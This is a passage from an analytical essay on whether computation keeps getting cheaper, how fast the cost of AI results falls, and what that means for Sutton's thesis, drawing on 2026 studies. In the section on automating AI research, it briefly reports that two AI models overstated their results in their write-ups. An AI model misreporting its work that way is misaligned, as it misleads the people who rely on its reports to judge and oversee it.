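Present chip technology also has an energy limit, but it is probably decades away. As a rough guess, an 8-bit multiplication and addition might switch 300 bits. At EEPower's practical minimum of 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit, the operation would use 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The H100 uses about 230 times as much. Epoch AI found that the peak efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning grew 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, chips would reach the minimum around 2044, 22 years after the H100's release. If the true minimum is ten times higher or lower, the date moves by about nine years.

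Going further would require a different kind of computer. Thompson and colleagues listed analog, optical and quantum designs in 2020, none of which had displaced GPUs and TPUs.

Forecasts based on a limit work best for very fast growth. Lohn and Musser put the yearly cost of the Apollo program at 2.2% of US GDP, while Carey's figures put NASA's entire budget at about 0.5%. If growth is elevenfold a year, this fourfold difference shifts the forecast end of the trend by only seven months. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth of training costs, it shifts the date by 19 months, and at the 1.28-fold yearly growth of energy efficiency, by more than five years. Growth can also slow before it reaches even a well-chosen limit. OpenAI's trend slowed when the largest run still cost about $10 million, and the slower growth that followed was still fast enough to multiply training compute a thousandfold in five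 years.

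## Measurements of the falling cost of a fixed result

During 2026 the rent for AI chips rose while the average price of AI-generated text fell. Both could happen because the cost of a result, such as a certain score on a test, has two parts:

cost of a result = cost per operation × number of operations needed

The cost of a result depends on the price of each operation and the number of operations needed. Sutton's premise concerns the price, and better algorithms reduce the number. If computation gets 1.5 times cheaper in a year and better methods cut the number of operations to a third, the result gets 4.5 times cheaper. If chip prices don't change, it still gets three times cheaper. The price customers pay also includes the seller's profit, so it can fall without any change in technology.

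### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to measure these effects separately. They collected archived language model prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always using the cheapest provider's price, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Counting tokens matters because a model that reasons at length can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice questions in PhD-level science), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software bugs.

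For each test they fitted a line:

log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The equation uses the log-odds of the score, and c is the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main sample excludes any model for which an earlier model had both a higher score and a lower price.

To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the analysis for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. Dividing the overall fall in price by the open-weight fall leaves the effect of shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-weight fall by the fall in hardware prices leaves the effect of improved algorithmic efficiency.

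| Yearly fall in price | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| From competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| From algorithmic efficiency | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The price of achieving a fixed score on the software test fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval ranges from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise.

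Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in adjusting for hardware. They assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI figure they cite is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this raises the bottom row to about 3.5, and using the more recent rise of 49% a year lowers it to about 3.1. At either rate, algorithms contributed far more than hardware.

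The choice of sample matters much more. Across all open-weight models, the price of achieving a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed fall in hardware costs. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers aim for speed or for abilities that these tests don't measure. That's reasonable, and a buyer who cares about price will choose from the best models anyway. But excluding every new model that didn't improve on an older one also builds some decline into the result.

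"Algorithmic efficiency" here broadly includes better training data, distillation (in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers), and training a small model for longer so that it performs well but stays cheap to run. Part of the fall in price may therefore come from developers using more computation during training.

### Epoch AI's larger estimate

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a faster fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

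In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. The cost fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which makes this an unusually favorable example.

If computation per dollar grows by 49% a year, cheaper hardware explains only about 16% of a 13-fold annual fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of almost nine includes everything else, such as changes in profit margins. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, pointed out that investors also cover AI companies' losses, so some of the low prices may be subsidies. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't separate these effects, so the remaining factor doesn't measure better methods alone.

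### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price of the same model | 1.1× |
| Zhu | Price adjusted for quality | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI | Compute needed to train to a fixed level | About 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed test score | 5–10× |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a fixed test score | 13× |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price of a fixed level of performance | 9–900× |

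The first two rows come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers 3,208 models. Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same product over time, and by that method AI prices fell by only about 10% a year. This method misses most of the improvement because customers save money mainly by switching to newer models.

Timing explains part of the difference between the two estimates for a fixed test score. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge extra until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest science scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. An average therefore depends on how many recently reached levels of performance it includes.

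Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900 comes from an earlier analysis based on the price per token. That analysis doesn't account for the extra tokens that newer models use, and it includes the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Epoch AI's threefold estimate concerns training compute and doesn't involve prices. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. The post lists this alongside a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold estimate from "The Price of Progress". The similarity between the figures means less than it seems to, because the last one measures the cost of running models.

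A cheaper fixed result does not necessarily mean a smaller bill. Zhu found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Methods also made earlier results cheaper, but new ones still took more and more computation. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held the cost of the science test constant, scores in their main sample improved only about half as fast.

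Zhu's work also shows how sensitive such estimates are to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. The evidence for a several-fold annual fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

### Why scaling needs efficiency

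Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives a reason why efficiency matters so much. The argument starts from the usual scaling law for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text:

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. C is compute, E is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, and K is a constant. In Lu's example, κ is 0.063, so halving the removable part of the loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute.

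Lu reads C as the work that a model's design calls for, regardless of how the chips carry it out. Shorter numbers or better software leave C unchanged but reduce the time and electricity needed to deliver it. If a developer spends the same resources every year and efficiency doubles β times a year, the total compute after t years, as a multiple of the starting amount, is

1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)

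The starting amount is one year's worth at the initial efficiency. Lu counts resources in energy, but the formula works equally well for a fixed budget in dollars:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute after ten years | Removable loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11× | 86% |
| Chips only, 1.49× | 130× | 73% |
| Chips 1.49×, algorithms 3× | 2.1 million× | 40% |

The last row counts better algorithms as extra compute. Researchers often call the combined quantity effective compute. On a fixed budget, then, cheaper chips alone would bring slow progress, and most of the improvement would come from better algorithms.

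Lu's claim that efficiency doublings are "required" is too strong for the short run, because higher spending has supplied about three-fifths of the growth in frontier training compute. The claim becomes more convincing once spending can no longer grow several-fold a year. Separating compute from efficiency also works better for numbers stored in fewer bits than for a new network design, which may change the loss curve.

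### The sudden improvement in OpenAI's models

OpenAI provided rare data on this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, measured before later stages of training. All were tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures for METR.

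Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The first line averages over uneven progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That drop equals more than three years of decline at the first line's rate, so progress after GPT-4 must have been very slow until 2026.

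Cheaper hardware can't explain the change. Over a short range, each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by a similar amount, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must double about seven times as often. If OpenAI's effective compute had been doubling every year during the slow period, it would then have had to grow about 137-fold a year. Chips were improving by about 50% a year, and the price of renting them was rising.

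Better methods could have made up the difference, but so could much larger training runs. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a new model from around March 2026 as combining the results of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, then applied the improvements it had saved up and used its increased computing capacity. This seems the most likely explanation, since OpenAI's total capacity had grown about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If so, the sevenfold figure partly reflects delayed gains and is a poor guide to how fast methods will improve next year.

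The loss figures also leave out a lot. They don't include reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Ivanov (2026) estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Methods applied after pretraining probably explain much of that improvement.

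Broader measures of ability don't show the same jump either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes kept to their earlier trends. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use many tokens of output, which a test of predicting the next token can't measure.

### Who pays for better methods

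Brooks objected in 2019 that people still build their own knowledge into the structure and training data of networks. If efficiency comes from human ingenuity, the cost of finding a better method should count as part of the cost of the result. That cost is considerable, since staff pay was a large part of the cost of developing the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

Finding a better method also takes computation. Magic, a small AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its model matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations. The training run cost about $0.5 million. But Magic's three earlier models used about 41 times as much compute as that run, which would cost about $20 million at the same rate, excluding salaries. The first success therefore cost more than $0.5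 million, though the cost per model falls if the company reuses the method in later models.

Such improvements are consistent with Sutton's argument even if they count as human knowledge, because he objects only to building in knowledge of a particular task. Magic made tens of changes to the network's design, its training objective, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the data. A better optimizer, for example, contains no knowledge of chemistry or programming. Pachocki similarly writes that the field's many techniques are mostly "*harnessing*" what comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text.

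The choice of data fits Sutton's account less well. Magic wanted a model for programming and AI research, and gave less priority to subjects such as local news. Magic's method was 120 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer science papers, but only 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from people deciding what the model should know. That is closer to Brooks's view, although the model still learns the material by a general method.

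### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods save more computation as models grow. In an invented example, two methods perform equally well at some small amount of compute. Above that amount, the removable loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05) for the old method and as C^(−0.06) for the new one. When the new method uses a million times the starting compute, the old method needs about 16 times as much compute as the new one to match it. At a trillion times, it needs about 250 times as much.

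Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the historical gain in training efficiency depended on scale. An earlier estimate had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They tested the main innovations in small models and added published estimates for others, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing sequences, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated to the largest models, the total rose to about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

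This supports Sutton's first step, that some methods keep improving with computation after others have fallen behind. But it also means that efficiency gains are a poor substitute for computation, because a lab that can't afford large models misses much of the gain. The extrapolation is also weak, since nobody trained an LSTM at the scale of a modern frontier model to check it.

Magic also found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones, so it tests each change by training three models that span a hundredfold range of compute. A researcher with only one small computer may therefore be unable to find out whether an idea works.

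In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker is more sceptical about scale, arguing that extra training compute has become a less reliable way to improve models and that small models keep overtaking much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which had come out about seven months earlier. Llama had less than a twentieth of the parameters, but its developers trained it on about four times as much text, so it used about a fifth of the compute. The comparison shows a gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show whether Llama's developers would have gained less than before from using more compute.

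In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining still brings gains. The figures count against a general plateau, but they can't settle Hooker's narrower claim about what compute achieves on its own, because OpenAI changed its methods and its compute at the same time. A scaling law implies diminishing returns, and the rising cost of the best test scores is consistent with that.

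### Buying ingenuity with computation

If AI systems could find better methods themselves, much of the human cost that Brooks emphasized would become a computing cost. In an October 2026 article, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

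So in this test, computation produced only a little ingenuity. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. A single task also can't measure how much AI helps human researchers who work with it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. He asks whether better AI could keep speeding up the research that produces better AI, even if the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

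The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's faster progress may come from the same advance in reinforcement learning that sped up OpenAI earlier, rather than from coding agents. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, so Anthropic's may not have depended on them either.

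An AI that produced excellent ideas would still have to test them to find out which work. If it followed Magic's procedure, ten times as many ideas would require ten times as many sets of test runs, so the price of computation would limit how many it could try.

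## A simple model of what slower growth does to the thesis

Suppose a general method would overtake a knowledge-based rival if it had F times as much computation as people can give it today. If available computation grows by a factor g each year, the method has enough after t years, when gᵗ = F. So

wait in years = ln F ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table works this out for F = 1,000. The last column gives the largest F that each growth rate can supply in five years, about the length of a doctorate.

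| What grows | Growth per year | Wait for 1,000× | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4.2× | 4.8 years | 1,300× |
| Computation per dollar, on a fixed budget | 1.49× | 17 years | 7× |
| Computation that doubles every 20 years | 1.035× | 199 years | 1.2× |
| Fixed budget, with methods that become 3× as efficient each year | 4.47× | 4.6 years | 1,800× |

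At Sutton's rate, a doubling every 18 months, the wait would be 15 years. Real chip prices delay his timetable by only about two years. The twenty-year doubling time that Brooks cited would stretch the wait to 200 years, but it describes a single processor running an ordinary program.

The first and last rows are almost the same, but only the last includes the effect of better methods. A frontier developer benefits from better methods too, and its wait is 2.7 years when both kinds of growth are included.

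Nobody knows F in advance, and a bad guess matters more when growth is slow. If the true F is twice the guess, the wait grows by six months at the frontier rate and by 20 years at the slowest one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes an early prediction that computer vision needed about a million times more computation, which Moore's law would supply in around 40 years, by 2016. AlexNet started the boom in image recognition in 2012, so the prediction was close, but one close guess doesn't show that people can usually estimate F.

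### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the rival method doesn't improve. If experts keep improving it, F rises during the wait. If F grows by 20% a year, the wait increases from 4.8 years to 5.5 at the frontier rate, and from 17 years to 32 on a fixed budget. At the slowest rate, the general method never catches up, because F grows faster than computation. Sutton would reply that knowledge-based methods level off, but weather models kept improving for decades.

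The assumption about efficiency matters even more. If methods become three times as efficient every year regardless of hardware, faster chips make little difference. A group whose computation never grew would wait 6.3 years instead of 4.6. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which require computation.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency depends only on the compute available for experiments. Suppose methods have become three times as efficient each year because that compute grew 4.2-fold a year. Growth of 1.49-fold a year means only 28% as many doublings, so efficiency would improve by a factor of 3^0.28, or about 1.36 a year. The waits for a thousandfold increase then look like this:

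| Growth in computation | No efficiency gains | 3× a year regardless | Gains that depend on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× a year | 4.8 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.49× a year | 17 years | 4.6 years | 10 years |
| Doubling every 20 years | 199 years | 6.1 years | 113 years |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for a single group with a fixed budget, since the group can read about methods that richer labs have tested. The column fits better if the whole field slows down. Even then, people can put more effort into finding efficient methods. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which human researchers also contribute, which weakens the link with compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, predicted that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat and that extra investment in algorithms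 would make up part of the loss.

Efficiency gains have also been smaller for small models. The gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could explain at small scales works out to at most 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a small group with a fixed budget would wait more than eight years for its thousandfold increase.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by training compute. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving too. But the paper suggests that developers may have favored algorithms that suit large models because compute was growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small models.

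Finally, the formula applies only when computation is the only thing missing. That isn't the case for Sutton's current project, an AI design called OaK. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he said in the MIT lecture that he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK mainly because the field still lacks reliable continual learning, the ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. A thousand times more computation would not supply the missing algorithm, though it would let researchers test more candidates.

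### Three readings of Sutton

Sutton's thesis could mean any of these:

1. Massively more computation arrives whatever AI researchers do.
2. Massively more computation arrives by some route, such as cheaper chips or larger budgets.
3. General methods win whenever the computation arrives, however long that takes.

The essay's word "inevitably" suggests that more computation will become available whatever researchers do. According to the blog post *Edmonton is a world leader in the science of artificial intelligence*, Sutton said much the same in a talk to technology entrepreneurs. He told them that Moore's law sets AI apart from other sciences, and that it feels slow "but it is inevitable".

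The shift to spending weakens this claim most. Computation per dollar keeps rising, and an AI researcher can benefit without doing anything, so the claim isn't false. But a sevenfold rise in five years accounts for only a little over a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute. Most of the rest came from companies choosing to spend more, which they could have chosen not to do.

The claim that more computation will become available one way or another has held up well so far, since training compute has grown much faster since 2010 than it did before. But most of the growth now depends on how much companies and investors will spend, which is harder to predict than chip prices. Spending also can't keep growing forever, and once it levels off, computation will grow only as fast as its price falls.

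Spending does not affect whether general methods win once they have enough computation. Only a comparison with knowledge-based methods could refute the claim that they do. But the claim gives a researcher little help in choosing what to work on, because it holds whether a general method wins in five years or in 200.

### What Sutton has said since 2019

Sutton still expects the cost of computing to fall. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), a research programme for the next five to ten years, predicts "steady exponential increases in computer power" from Moore's law and its generalizations. It adds that computer power is "never infinite", and that as computer power grows, it does more to determine how well a system performs, so using it efficiently matters more. The paper also criticises AI researchers for often working as if computation were unlimited,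 whereas in 2019 Sutton had criticised researchers for treating it as constant.

In a talk the same year, he put the chance of AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four. Amii reports that he expected the odds to rise sharply after that, because computing power gets cheaper every year. So he was still using the price of computation to predict when AI would arrive, as well as to explain its past.

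By the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton was more concerned about data. He said that language models scale with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet", and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The Tech reports that he made a similar point at MIT in May 2026, calling language models both an example and a counterexample of his lesson. They use massive computation, but they also rely on human knowledge in their training data. On this view, larger budgets could delay the lesson by keeping a method that relies on human knowledge ahead for longer.

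Sutton seems unenthusiastic about large budgets. When a Sequoia Capital interviewer remarked that AI labs don't simply want to spend all their money, he joked that using lots of energy is "how they show they're real men". His company, Oak Lab, aims to run a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts within five to ten years. His co-founder Khurram Javed admitted that this is impossible with current technology, because storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. They are counting on cheaper, more efficient computation and better algorithms, much as Sutton did in his original argument.

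### Growth that depends on AI's own returns

For most of AI's history, researchers got faster chips because of demand from other markets, such as processors for offices and GPUs for video games. AI was a small customer, which probably explains why the AI winters had so little effect on how much compute researchers used. Even after a decade of disappointing results, researchers could buy far more computation per dollar than before.

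Larger budgets don't have this protection. If AI products earn less than investors expect, investors can stop paying for growth. Suppose frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year for two years, after which budgets freeze and only chips improve. A thousandfold increase then takes about 12 years instead of five. If budgets fall back to where they started, it takes 17 years, the same as if they had never grown, although people would keep what they learned during the boom.

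A collapse could also slow the improvement of chips, because AI developers now pay for much of the work of designing them. In the short run, though, it would lower rental prices, because owners of idle chips would have to compete for customers. A university group might then get more computation than it had during the boom. If the rent for a B200 fell from its December 2026 level back to its March level, a fixed budget would rent nearly four times as many.

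Growth in computing that depends on higher spending need not be temporary, because success can pay for further growth. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which more compute gives a company better models, which attract customers and developers, whose money pays for the next generation of infrastructure. If general methods do improve with computation, they can therefore help pay for the computation they need.

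But the cycle pays for itself only while revenue keeps up with costs. The cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year, or about 80-fold in five years. To keep this up for another five years while spending the same share of its revenue on training, a company would need about 80 times the revenue. Investors can cover a shortfall for a while, and already help to do so for some of the largest cloud companies. The cycle can also reverse if disappointing models bring in fewer customers and less money to train the next ones.

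### A company, a university group and a small robot

Whether Sutton's thesis is useful to someone depends on how fast their own computation grows. Power, rather than money, usually limits a small robot's computation, so the table uses the 1.28-fold yearly growth in GPU energy efficiency for it.

| | Growth per year | Wait for 1,000× | Wait with 3× efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | 4.2× | 4.8 years | 2.7 years |
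| University group on a fixed budget | 1.49× | 17 years | 4.6 years |
| Small robot on a fixed power supply | 1.28× | 28 years | 5.1 years |

The frontier company has the best reason to follow Sutton's advice. A general method that needs a thousand times more computation can produce results within one planning period if the company can raise the money.

The university group also starts from much less. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A thousand times four GPUs is 4,000, and frontier companies already have many times that number. The researcher might wait 17 years to run an experiment that a company could run now. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

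University budgets aren't completely fixed. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at American computing departments that grant doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, or 8% a year before inflation. If spending on computation rose at that rate, the wait would fall from 17 years to 14. But the growth is uneven. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely rose.

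Shared computers help too. A pilot programme for a national AI research resource supported about 900 American research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national shared systems from 2014 to 2023.

A lack of GPUs doesn't shut academics out of research altogether. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to have more citations, but the researchers found no strong link between computing and whether authors worked in universities or industry. The survey covers only people who published, so it leaves out projects that researchers dropped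 for lack of GPUs.

A university group can still follow Sutton's advice by inventing a general method and leaving a company to scale it up. The thesis could then hold for the field even though the inventors never had the computation. But Magic's experience suggests that the group may not be able to tell from small models whether its method is worth a company's money.

The robot is in a better position than its 28-year wait suggests, as long as it only has to run a network trained in a data centre. But Sutton and colleagues propose agents that learn and plan continuously, with no separate training period. A robot of that kind would have to learn on its own battery power or over a radio link, so Brooks's objection about power would apply most strongly to the designs Sutton favors.

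### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a model built on a small budget will eventually be nearly as good as one built on a large budget. Each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the last, so a company that keeps multiplying its budget gains less each time.

They compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a training run, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold for both. The small developer never raises its budget, while the frontier developer's grows 3.57-fold a year. Loss follows a scaling law of the same form as Lu's:

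loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute, which counts better algorithms too. The formula gives these values for the removable loss, the part above 1.7:

| Years | Frontier budget | Removable loss, small developer | Removable loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
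| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues, using an older scaling law, find that it peaks after about ten years. By year 20, the frontier developer would be spending roughly the world's entire output on one training run, so its budget would have to stop growing before then. That hardly affects the argument, because the developer would lose its lead sooner if its budget stopped growing.

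The small developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss closes. After ten years, its model is as good as the frontier model from about five years earlier. After 20 years, it is nearly ten years behind. For an ability that appears only above some level of compute, this delay matters more than the gap in loss.

The assumption that both developers gain equally from better algorithms also looks doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also led by Hans Gundlach, found much smaller gains at small scales. If the small developer's algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the gap after ten years is about 0.25 instead of 0.09. The gap still shrinks eventually, but much more slowly.

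Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap in loss can matter a lot in competition. At the historical rate for chess, a program whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year would gain about 134 Elo points a year on a rival with a fixed budget, until the stronger program approached perfect play. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which systems can learn things that aren't in human text.

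Their evidence from real models is mixed. They compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap in scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had narrowed quickly. When they used the number of parameters as a rough measure of training compute, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed to stay the same or grow. So people who only want to run a good model cheaply may be catching up, but there is little sign yet that people who train their own models are.
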